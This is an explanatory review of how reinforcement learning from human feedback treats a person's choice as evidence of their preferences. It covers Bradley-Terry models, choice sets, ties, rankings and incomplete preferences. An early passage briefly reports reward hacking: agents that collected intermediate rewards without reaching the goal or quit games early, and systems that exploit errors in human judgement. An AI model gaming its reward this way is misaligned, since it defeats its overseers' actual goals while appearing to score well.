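# What a single choice cannot say: ties, rankings and dis-preference in models of human feedback

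## How a choice is read as evidence of what a person wants

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of how those systems behave. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule in advance that gives the system's actions a numerical score (the reward), and the system adjusts itself to collect more reward. In RLHF, people instead compare samples of behaviour, often two at a time, and choose the better one. A program then searches for a scoring rule that would explain their choices.

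Inferring what a person wants from their feedback requires a theory of how people give feedback. The usual theory treats each piece of feedback as a choice in which the person picked one option from a set, roughly because it was the best. Critics think this loses too much when a person finds several options equally good, could have ranked them all, or wanted to say that one of them was bad. Defenders think the theory can cover such cases. Much of the disagreement depends on the details of the model.

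### Why learn a reward from people

Writing a good scoring rule by hand is hard. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what rule would suit a household robot or a car in busy city traffic. Rules that look sensible also fail. The survey cites agents that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour like this, which scores well under the rule but doesn't serve the rule's purpose.

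An engineer could have people demonstrate the task instead. But good demonstrations are not always available, it is hard for a system trained on them to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Few would want a car to drive exactly as they do, for example. People usually find it easier to judge behaviour than to demonstrate it, and in 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from such judgements, under the name preference-based reinforcement learning. The term "RLHF" came later and now covers a wider range of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues note a continuing debate, including the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, and they do not claim that this approach settles the problem of specifying goals.

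### Reward functions, choice sets and groundings

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalized the choice theory in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They argue that many kinds of feedback, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, are choices of the same sort, and describe each with the same few parts.

A reward function assigns each possible behaviour a number that represents how much the person wants it. For a robot, a behaviour is a trajectory, meaning everything the robot does over a fixed period. For a language model, it is a response to a prompt.

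The choice set contains the options the person picked from, according to the theory. It can be explicit, as when an annotator sees two responses side by side, or imagined, as when someone demonstrates a route through a room and is treated as having picked it from all the routes they could have taken. Jeon and colleagues warn that an imagined set is risky because the system's designer may get it wrong. Suppose a person saw only options A and C and took A. If the designer assumes that B was also on offer, the system will count the pick as evidence that A is at least as good as B, even though the person expressed no view on B.

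A grounding maps a piece of feedback to the behaviour whose reward it expresses. For a comparison of two responses, the map is trivial because the options are already behaviours. A spoken instruction such as "Do not go over the water" is not a behaviour and has no reward of its own, so Jeon and colleagues ground it in all the trajectories that obey it, treat each as equally likely, and use their average reward.

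### The Boltzmann model

People do not always pick the best option, so the theory gives every option some chance. If r is the reward function and S the choice set, the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c | r, S) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in S, and r(c) stands for the reward of whatever behaviour c is grounded in. This is the Boltzmann model, or the logit model to economists. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person goes for the higher reward.

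If three options, A, B and C, have rewards 2, 2 and 0, and β is 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 15.78. The person picks A with probability 0.47, B with probability 0.47 and C with probability 0.06. At β = 0, rewards make no difference and each option has a probability of one third. At β = 3, the chance of C falls to about one in a thousand, and A and B split the rest equally. A negative β describes somebody who tends to pick the worst option.

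Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning they settle for an option above some satisfactory threshold instead of searching for the best. They require the person's average reward to fall short of the maximum by a set amount, then take the distribution with the greatest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond that requirement. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. In the example, β = 1 corresponds to an average reward of 1.87, compared with 2 for a perfect chooser and 1.33 for a random one.

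The translation loses part of Simon's idea. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 would accept either of the others but never C, whereas the Boltzmann chooser takes C about one time in sixteen.

A second derivation comes from the study of consumer and travel choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a random utility model, in which a person perceives each option's reward with a random error and chooses the option that looks best. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the model gives the same formula with β equal to 1.

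Each derivation shows which assumptions make the exponential the natural default, but neither is evidence about how people actually choose. One consequence of these assumptions is that the ratio of A's probability to C's is 7.39 whatever other options are available. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, causes problems when some options are near-copies of others.

### Choices as inequalities

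As β grows without limit, the person picks only options with the highest reward. A pick then places a set of constraints on the reward function: the chosen option is at least as good as every other. If the person picks A from the three options, this means

r(A) ≥ r(B) and r(A) ≥ r(C).

The true rewards of 2, 2 and 0 satisfy both inequalities, but so would rewards of 2, 0 and 0, or of 5, 1 and 4. A reward that assigns the same number to everything satisfies any list of such inequalities, so the inequalities alone can never rule out that the person has no preferences.

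Jeon and colleagues illustrate the constraints with a robot crossing a grid of squares that contains a rug. The reward is a weighted sum of features: whether the robot crosses the rug, whether it dirties the rug, and whether it reaches the goal. A person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it. This preference rules out the half of the space of possible weights in which crossing the rug is good. It doesn't constrain the weight on reaching the goal, because both paths reach it and a choice carries information only about the ways in which the options differ.

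### Updating on a choice

With β finite, a choice shifts belief by degrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function after the choice is proportional to its probability before the choice, multiplied by the probability it gave to the option that the person picked:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, S) · P(r).

Suppose a system assigns equal probability to two reward functions. The first gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 2 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 2 and 2. The person picks A. That choice has probability 0.47 under the first function and 0.06 under the second, so the probability of the first function rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the person picks A again, that probability rises to 0.98. Feedback from different occasions, or of different kinds, can be combined by multiplying probabilities in the same way, provided that each piece is independent of the others once the reward is fixed.

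The exact calculation is usually infeasible when the space of reward functions is large, so researchers either approximate the full distribution or look only for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. For language models, that function is a large neural network.

When the choice set has two members the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 1,

P(A over C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(C))) = σ(r(A) − r(C)),

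where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. In the example, the person prefers A to C with probability 0.88 and A to B with probability exactly one half.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They collect comparisons between its responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

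The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces one number for a prompt and response. Training lowers the quantity

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)),

averaged over all the comparisons. A pair that the reward model puts in the right order by a margin of 2 costs 0.13; a pair that it puts in the wrong order by the same margin costs 2.13.

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model tries to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started from. Zeng and colleagues give the ideal solution. The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the starting model produced A, B and C equally often and λ were 1, the trained model would produce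 them with probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The formula that described the person's choices now describes the model's responses. Developers lower λ when they want a stronger push towards high reward, and C then almost disappears.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the ideal solution to express the reward difference between two responses as a difference in how much more likely each has become since the start of training. The language model can then train on the comparisons directly. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Zeng and colleagues stress that the two methods can produce different results, and they repeat a small example in which DPO shifts probability onto a third response that the data did not cover.

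In 2026, this approach is still the default for training that relies on judgements of better and worse. According to the online text of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models. But this kind of training is a smaller share of the whole than it was. Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a piece of mathematics or code is right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds rubric rewards to the list, in which a language model grades a response on several explicit criteria and the training program combines the grades into a single number.

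Checkers and rubrics score each response by itself, so nobody has to model a choice, but they have not replaced preference data. Zeng and colleagues recount that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, trained one version of its R1 reasoning model purely on rule-based rewards and found that it wrote poorly, for example by mixing languages. For the final version, DeepSeek brought back example answers and preference-based learning in the later stages. Some preference labels now come from AI models instead of people. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and developers fit the same choice model to them.

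A separate, long-standing objection to Bradley-Terry is that a single reward function always yields a consistent order, but a group of people may not have one. Zeng and colleagues give an example of three people who each rank three answers consistently. Two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle. One response is to drop the reward and learn the pairwise preferences directly, though this makes the optimisation problem harder. Zeng and colleagues cite a text summarisation experiment in which a model trained this way won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against one trained by RLHF.

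### What choices leave open

Adding the same number k to every reward in the Boltzmann formula multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(βk). This factor cancels, so every choice probability is unchanged.

If A, B and C have rewards of −3, −3 and −5 instead of 2, 2 and 0, the person picks them with the same probabilities. A system that starts out giving these two reward functions equal probability would still do so after a million choices, since both give every choice the same probability. Comparisons can't distinguish them either, because Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards. The constraint form can't do so because adding the same number to both sides of an inequality doesn't change whether it holds.

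| Rewards of A, B and C | β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| −3, −3, −5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

In the last row, doubling the rewards and halving β also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully. Modellers usually set β to 1, so the scale of the rewards reflects both how much the person cares and how carefully they choose.

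Practitioners know about the constant. Oakland University's teaching page *Reward Model Training Demo* states that only differences in reward matter. The documentation page *reward trainer*, for a library that fits reward models, describes an optional term that pulls the average reward towards zero, with a recommended weight of 0.01. This term adds no information about the person, and zero on the resulting scale does not mean "acceptable".

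None of this harms the standard pipeline. The constant cancels from the ideal trained model, just as it cancelled from the choice probabilities, because the rescaling removes it. It can also differ between prompts, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, subtracts the average score of a batch of responses before it updates the model, so a constant cancels there too, even when the scores came from a checker and were meaningful on their own. The constant becomes a problem when someone reads the reward as an absolute mark, for instance to decide whether the best available response is good enough to send.

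The comparisons alone cannot determine the constant. Zeng and colleagues state that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once the reward of one reference option is known. For example, the same comparisons put A and B at 2 if C is worth 0, and at −3 if C is worth −5.

### Where the dispute lies

When a person picks A from A, B and C, the record doesn't show whether they value B just as highly. Some data collectors let people report ties. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, mentions studies in which raters can answer that the first response is better, that the second is, or that the two are tied. The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie. The assumptions that Zeng and colleagues place behind a reward function are stricter, since they require one of any two options to be better than the other. One dispute is therefore whether repeated single picks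 can reveal that several options are tied for best, or whether the model needs a new kind of answer.

The same person could also have ranked all three options, with A and B tied and C last. Plackett-Luce, a common model of rankings, treats a ranking as a sequence of Boltzmann choices. Researchers disagree about whether a ranking therefore fits within the theory or shows where it fails, and about how much can be learned from the extra answers in practice.

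Dis-preference is harder to infer from a choice than ties or rankings. Someone may pick A while thinking it poor, and mainly want to report that C is unacceptable. The pick shows at most that C is worse than A. If the rewards for A, B and C are −3, −3 and −5, for example, the pick doesn't reveal that all three are negative. Defenders of the choice model can add an option such as "none of these", so that a person can reject everything offered. Critics reply that judging something to be bad is not a choice among options.

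## The case that choice is general enough

Jeon and colleagues count switching a robot off as a choice because the person could have left it running, even though nobody presented those two options. Once the modeller writes down the alternative, switching the robot off becomes an ordinary comparison of two behaviours. If the same approach works for most kinds of feedback, then ties, rankings and complaints may need only a better set of options and no change to the theory.

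### Turning feedback into choices

The choice set for the off switch has two members: switch off, or do nothing. Neither is a robot behaviour, so each needs a grounding. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. Switching off at time t stands for whatever the robot did up to t, followed by standing still for the rest of the period. The Boltzmann model then gives

P(off | r) = exp(β · r(stop)) / (exp(β · r(stop)) + exp(β · r(continue))),

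and a perfectly rational person switches off only if standing still is at least as good as carrying on.

The two trajectories are identical up to time t. If the reward is a sum over moments, the shared part cancels, and switching the robot off gives no evidence about whether its earlier behaviour was bad. Jeon and colleagues write that the robot should infer a "tragically low reward" for what it was about to do. Their formula supports only the weaker conclusion that carrying on was probably worse than standing still.

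Other kinds of feedback go through the same two steps.

| Feedback | What the person could have done (choice set) | What the choice stands for (grounding) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two trajectories | The trajectory picked |
| Demonstration | Perform any possible trajectory | The trajectory performed |
| Physical correction | Push the robot by any amount | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
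| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping at that moment, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Give any instruction in the vocabulary | All trajectories that obey it, each equally likely |

Jeon and colleagues even treat the state of a room as a choice. If a carpet beside a paved path is pristine, earlier occupants must have chosen to keep off it, and the robot should too. Fitting this case into the common form required changing the calculation. The original method added up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state, but the choice version first averages the rewards of those pasts. The two calculations generally give different answers, so fitting a method into the common form can change what a system learns.

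Demonstrations are hard to model as choices in practice because the denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over every trajectory the person could have performed. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that such encodings "naively require a large—possibly infinite—set of choices". Some researchers approximate the sum. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead split a demonstration into a series of choices, one for each action, and value each action by the reward that can follow from it. The objection is about how much computation is needed, so it gives no reason to doubt that a demonstration is a choice.

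Instructions matter most to the dispute because one instruction can stand for many behaviours. Suppose a robot can pass a rug on the left (A), pass it on the right (B) or cross it (C), and the person values these at 2, 2 and 0. The instruction "Avoid the rug" is grounded in A and B together, with an average reward of 2. Defenders of the choice model can therefore cite instructions as an accepted case in which a person endorses a whole set of behaviours with one choice.

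But an average hides differences within the set. Rewards of 4, 0 and 0 would also give "avoid the rug" a value of 2. A system can distinguish the two possibilities by considering what else the person could have said. Suppose the alternatives were "go left", "go right", "cross the rug" and "go any way you like". With β at 1, the person says "avoid the rug" with probability 0.27 if the rewards are 2, 2 and 0, but only 0.11 if they are 4, 0 and 0, since somebody who cared only about A would probably have said "go left". A system that initially assigned equal probability to the two reward functions would now give the first a probability of 0.72.

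Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, in which the listener considers what the speaker chose not to say. Jeon and colleagues point out that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of such reasoning. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The choice model accounts for this because it includes the other instructions the person could have given.

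### Combining different kinds of feedback

For n independent pieces of feedback of any kind, the earlier rule of multiplying probabilities becomes

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Πᵢ [ exp(βᵢ · r(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(c′)) ],

where each sum runs over the choice set for that piece of feedback. Each piece has its own β, so the modeller can allow for a person who compares videos carefully but pushes a heavy robot arm clumsily.

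Jeon and colleagues try this on a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They start with 1,371 possible weightings of these goals. First, a designer supplies a reward function that produces good behaviour in two training environments. Many weightings remain, and some produce bad trajectories in two test environments. The designer then improves one of the robot's trajectories and answers a single comparison. After that, every remaining weighting produces the right behaviour in all four environments. Jeon and colleagues used the constraint form and error-free feedback, so the example shows how different types of feedback can be combined but gives little evidence of how well real people would do.

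A common form also lets a system choose which kind of feedback to request next. In the same authors' simulations with 50 different true reward functions, demonstrations taught the system most at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. Larian and colleagues reach a similar result from the geometry of the constraints. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations leave the smallest range of possible rewards and emergency stops leave the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the smallest range, because any two trajectories can be compared.

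So the formalism was still useful in 2026. But the four kinds of feedback that Larian and colleagues study (demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops) all reduce to statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another. None of them involves a tie or an absolute judgement, which are the cases in dispute.

### The choice of feedback type as evidence

Multiplying probabilities assumes that the person isn't choosing between kinds of feedback, but often they are. Somebody who switches a robot off could perhaps have nudged it onto a better path, and their not doing so is informative. Jeon and colleagues call this selection a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, with probability proportional to exp(β₀ · V), where V is the average reward they would get by using that kind in their usual way. They then pick specific feedback of that kind.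 The coefficient β₀ measures how carefully they make the first decision.

A small example shows how much the first stage can matter. Suppose a system is unsure whether lava is harmful or mild. Standing still is worth 0 either way. If lava is harmful, carrying on is worth −4 and the only available correction is worth −2. If lava is mild, carrying on is worth −1 and the correction is worth 2. The person switches the robot off. That choice alone raises the probability that lava is harmful only from 0.50 to 0.57, since stopping is better than carrying on in both cases. If the system also considers that the person chose not to make the correction, the probability rises to 0.93 (with every β at 1), because someone who could have corrected the robot would very likely have done so if the lava were mild.

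The authors tested the idea in a grid with lava, where a simulated person could switch the robot off or correct it. In one layout every correction ran through lava, so switching off was the sensible choice, and a robot that reasoned about the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad. In the other, the person sensibly corrected the robot, and it learned that reaching the goal mattered. The robot that reasoned about the meta-choice did better in new environments than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew with β₀.

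However, the simulated person was designed to follow the two-stage model. When the authors simulated somebody who picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed otherwise formed badly distorted beliefs and chose worse behaviour. Real people may have other reasons for their choice, such as not knowing that corrections are possible or finding them tiring. In the lava example, if the person didn't know about corrections, their feedback would justify a probability of only 0.57, but the system would arrive at 0.93.

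### Enlarging the set of answers

The main reply to critics extends the same idea from behaviours to answers. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues define the choice set as all the answers that a question allows. If the question is "which of these two is better?", the set contains two answers. If the question is "rank these", it contains every possible ranking. Three responses have six possible rankings without ties, and the person chooses one of them. On this view, critics who say that a single choice cannot express a ranking have assumed that the options must be responses, when they can also be rankings.

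This gives a general recipe, which is to list every answer the person could have given and then decide which behaviour, or mixture of behaviours, each answer stands for. Jeon and colleagues offer it as a way to handle types of feedback that nobody has invented yet. In their example, a person watches a trajectory and marks the best stretch of a given length. The choice set is every stretch of that length, and each stretch stands for itself.

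Kaufmann and colleagues claim that the recipe covers almost all the feedback types in their survey. Jeon and colleagues more cautiously accept that the formalism won't fit every kind of feedback, but believe it fits many, including some that seem to have a more obvious literal reading.

The first half of the recipe, listing the possible answers, is easy. Information gets lost in the second half, grounding those answers. For example, if a modeller grounds each ranking in its top response, "A, B, C" and "A, C, B" stand for the same behaviour and always have the same probability. Kaufmann and colleagues remark that a grounding for full or partial orders is easy to find, but they don't give one.

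Critics who say the choice model cannot represent some kind of feedback might mean one of two things. The first is a mathematical claim that no choice set and grounding would give sensible probabilities, which a single working encoding refutes. The second is a claim about practice, that a working encoding exists but modellers normally use one that ignores the information. The enlarged choice set is a good answer to the mathematical claim, but it doesn't help a developer whose reward model was trained on single clicks.

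### A test case: ratings

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of whether choice is general enough. They trained simulated robots and vehicles on six kinds of feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10, and in an appendix they describe each kind in terms of choice sets and groundings. For a rating, each option is the trajectory being rated paired with a possible score, and the grounding maps each pair back to the trajectory.

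If ξ is the trajectory, the Boltzmann formula then gives each of the ten scores the probability

exp(β · r(ξ)) / (10 · exp(β · r(ξ))) = 1/10.

Under this formula, a superb trajectory is as likely to get a 1 as a 10. Every reward function gives every score the same probability, so a system would learn nothing from any number of ratings. Letting β grow without limit doesn't help, because the constraint becomes r(ξ) ≥ r(ξ), which is always true.

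Metz and colleagues don't use this formula to learn from ratings. A separate table in the appendix gives the constraint for a rating as r(ξ) = score, and in training they minimise the squared difference between the score and the model's predicted total reward for the trajectory. This amounts to assuming that the score is the true reward plus normally distributed error. The method worked in most of their robot-locomotion tests, where the reward models trained on ratings correlated highly with the true reward. But it replaces the choice model with a measurement model. The constraint doesn't follow from the choice set and grounding in the other table, and they say they follow the choice formalism for relative feedback, such as comparisons.

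These ratings came from a program that sorted the true rewards into ten bands, so the experiment can't show how well the method would cope with human raters. It does show that ratings can hold a lot of information that the appendix's encoding would discard. The appendix also leaves out ties. The main text lets a person answer that two trajectories are equal, but the appendix's choice set for comparisons contains only the two trajectories.

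A choice set and grounding can work for ratings if the modeller already knows the rewards of some reference behaviours. Suppose there are three scores, "poor", "fair" and "good", and two reference trajectories worth 0 and 1. "Good" can stand for the trajectory being rated, "poor" for the reference worth 0, and "fair" for an even chance of the rated trajectory or the reference worth 1. At β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

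| Reward of the rated trajectory | P("poor") | P("fair") | P("good") |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

These are sensible ratings, so the mathematical claim that the choice model can't represent ratings is false as stated. But the encoding is contrived. People who call a response "fair" aren't thinking of a coin toss between it and something else, and a modeller would need evidence that their ratings follow these probabilities.

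The encoding also depends on the two known rewards. A constant added to every reward, including those of the references, still cancels for any choice set, however large, as long as each answer stands for a fixed mixture of behaviours. So the critics are right, mathematically, that enlarging the set of answers can't reveal the absolute level of a reward unless something other than the choices fixes it.

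### When the assumed choice set is wrong

Even a good encoding can mislead if the designer is wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

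The error can reverse what a system learns. Suppose A, B, C and D are worth 2, 2, 0 and −1, but the person can only choose between C and D, and picks C. The system is deciding between the true rewards and a reversed version in which A, B, C and D are worth 0, 0, 2 and 3, and it starts out equally confident in both.

| Choice set that the system assumes | Probability it gives the true rewards after the pick |
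|---|---|
| C, D (correct) | 0.73 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | 0.07 |

The last row has the largest error because C is the worst option in the assumed set, so picking it looks like a strong preference for bad things. Adding D to the set reduces the error because picking C then also counts as avoiding something worse.

Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grids where a robot learned from demonstrations. They measured regret, meaning the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the right choice set. Negative regret means the wrong set happened to help.

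| Who had the best demonstration in their set | Robot's assumed set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Robot only | Larger | 0.23 |
| Robot only | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong choice set often did no harm. A few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7, account for the large average in the last row. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns each loss into an equal gain. The paper proves that the expected regret is zero when the person would give the same demonstration from either set and each pairing is as likely as its reverse.

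They suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the worst case less likely. But one of their experiments shows that this can also go wrong. They simulated a person who took "goal" to mean the end of the route, and so considered only routes that finished there. The best of these was long and ran through lava. The robot's assumed set contained all of these routes plus one that avoided the lava, so it treated the safe route as one the person had rejected, and its regret was 0.67. Most of the other choice sets in the study were random, which the authors acknowledge isn't realistic.

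Modellers can enlarge the set of answers to include ties or rankings, but this is safest when the designer also changes the question so that the annotator can give the extra answers. When an annotator has to rank three responses, the designer knows that rankings were the options. But suppose the annotator could only click on one response, and a modeller later adds "A and B are equally good" to the imagined answers. The model will then treat a click on A as a decision not to report a tie, although the annotator had no way to report one.

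## The case that a single choice discards what the person meant

An annotator asked for a single choice must pick one response even when two seem equally good or too different to compare. Critics of the choice model start from this problem. Economists face it too when they infer preferences from purchases, and they have worked out which facts about a person they can and can't infer from a choice.

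### One pick, or everything the person would accept

A choice function takes a set of options and returns exactly one of them. A choice correspondence returns every option the person would be content to choose. If A, B and C are worth 2, 2 and 0, the correspondence returns both A and B, but a choice function has to return just one of them.

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which a person can be content to choose an option. An option is a maximum if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. The definitions are equivalent when the person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who can't compare A with B may have both as maximal options and no maximum.

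Reading a pick as "at least as good as the rest" assumes that the person's preferences are complete. Danan makes this point about economics in *Dissertation Abstract*, arguing that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if the preferences are complete. Otherwise, a pick of A over B shows at most that B was not better. Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by asking people for every option they would choose, and the experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let people select several options at once.

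### Four people who click on A

Suppose four people each see the same three draft replies to a worried patient. Draft A scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for kindness, B scores 0 for accuracy and 2 for kindness, and C scores 0 on both. All four people choose A, but for different reasons.

| Person | View of the drafts | Rewards of A, B and C | Long-run share of picks for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Only accuracy matters | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
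| Omar | Accuracy and kindness count equally, so A and B tie | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Priya | Both matter, but she can't weigh one against the other | None fits | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Tom | Only accuracy matters, and all three drafts are unfit to send | −3, −5, −5 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |

The shares come from the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Priya has no reward function, so for her row we assume that she picks at random between A and B, and picks C by mistake as often as Omar does.

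Repeated choices can distinguish Maya from Omar. Ten answers split evenly between A and B are about 120 times more probable under Omar's rewards than under Maya's. But this assumes that Omar breaks ties at random. If he always clicks on the first of two equally good drafts, and A always comes first, his answers will look as if Maya had chosen very consistently. Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss a person who picks one option over another 99 per cent of the time. The two options may be tied, with a habit favouring one of them, but a strict preference with an occasional slip seems more likely.

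No number of choices among these drafts can distinguish Maya from Tom, because their rewards differ only by a constant. Tom needs another way to answer, such as an option to reject all three drafts.

Omar and Priya also match on every set made from A, B and C, but a new draft could tell them apart.

All of these comparisons rely on frequencies, which require repeated answers from the same person. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss can use just one label per pair, and a chat product that shows a user two replies may get only one click before the conversation continues. Even when several annotators label the same pair, an even split could come from people like Omar, people like Priya, or two groups with firm, opposite opinions.

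### The small-improvement test

Suppose an editor adds a kind sentence to draft A without making it less accurate. The new draft, A+, scores 2 for accuracy and 1 for kindness. Omar values it at 3 and prefers it to both A and B. Priya prefers A+ to A, since it is just as accurate and kinder. But A+ is less kind than B, so she still can't compare those two.

The small-improvement test distinguishes options that are equally good from options that are incomparable. If A and B are equally good, a slightly better A should beat B, but if they are incomparable, it need not. Economists often use a little money as the improvement, so "A plus a dollar" beats A but may not beat B.

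*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) builds a theory of choice on this distinction, against the common belief that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete. The usual consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if a person ever accepts A when B is available, she must also accept A whenever both are available and she accepts B. Priya breaks this rule because she would accept either A or B when offered only those two, but would accept A+ or B and reject A when offered all three. Eliaz and Ok weaken the rule so that she must accept A only if, for each option she accepts now, she has accepted A when that option was available. She has never accepted A when A+ was available, so her choices satisfy this weaker rule.

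The theory classes two options as equally good when the person treats them alike in comparisons with every other option. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that this condition doesn't further restrict the person's choices. It is partly a convention for labelling them. If nobody ever shows Priya a draft like A+, the theory will class A and B as tied.

Noise makes the test harder to run. Ok and Tserenjigmid's version for repeated choices uses only which options a person ever picks. The Boltzmann model gives every option some chance of being picked, so it trivially passes their test for indifference, as if the person found all the options equally good. They warn that passing is necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

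Suppose Priya splits evenly between A and B, splits evenly between A+ and B, and always picks A+ over A. Under Bradley-Terry, the two even splits imply that A, B and A+ have the same reward, so she should also split evenly between A+ and A. No reward function can reproduce her answers. If the three comparisons occur equally often, the best-fitting rewards for A+, B and A are 0.76, 0 and −0.76. The fitted model then predicts that she will pick A+ over B 68 per cent of the time and B over A 68 per cent of the time, although she has neither preference. The fit places B between the other two because the model must assign it some reward.

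Detecting the problem takes many answers. With β at 1, Omar picks A+ over B 73 per cent of the time and Priya 50 per cent. Telling them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way takes about 45 answers to that one comparison. If the improvement were worth 0.2 instead of 1, it would take nearly 1,100. A larger improvement is easier to detect, but it can also lead Priya to prefer the improved draft, as Omar does. For example, a draft that scored 2 on both counts would be as kind as B and more accurate.

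### The argument against assuming completeness

A reward function that gives each response a single number can't represent Priya's view, because for any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call a situation like hers a preferential gap and trace it to values that have no common scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

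A defender might reply that such preferences are irrational, so a system should correct them. The usual argument is a money pump. Priya holds A+ and has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A. If a trader offers her B for A+ and then A for B, she may accept both trades and end up with A, which she likes less than A+.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work in decision theory, which is never to accept something worse than an option you have already turned down. Priya gave up A+, so she refuses A and the money pump fails. To follow the rule, she has to remember past offers, but she doesn't have to rank A+ against B. They add that many decision theorists require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that someone could add the missing rankings without contradiction.

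That weaker standard also partly supports the defenders, because Priya's preferences can be extended. The fitted rewards above are one such extension, since they put A+ above A as she does. But B could equally be placed above A+ or below A. Her answers don't favour any of these placements, and a reward model has to use one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this can do harm, because a system that treats one career as the best outcome for somebody might steer them towards it before they have formed a preference. They want systems to leave gaps in a person's preferences unfilled, and they list ways to represent those gaps, such as rewards with several components or utilities that are intervals. With two components, Priya's view is the pair of scores, and one draft is better than another if it is at least as good on both and better on one.

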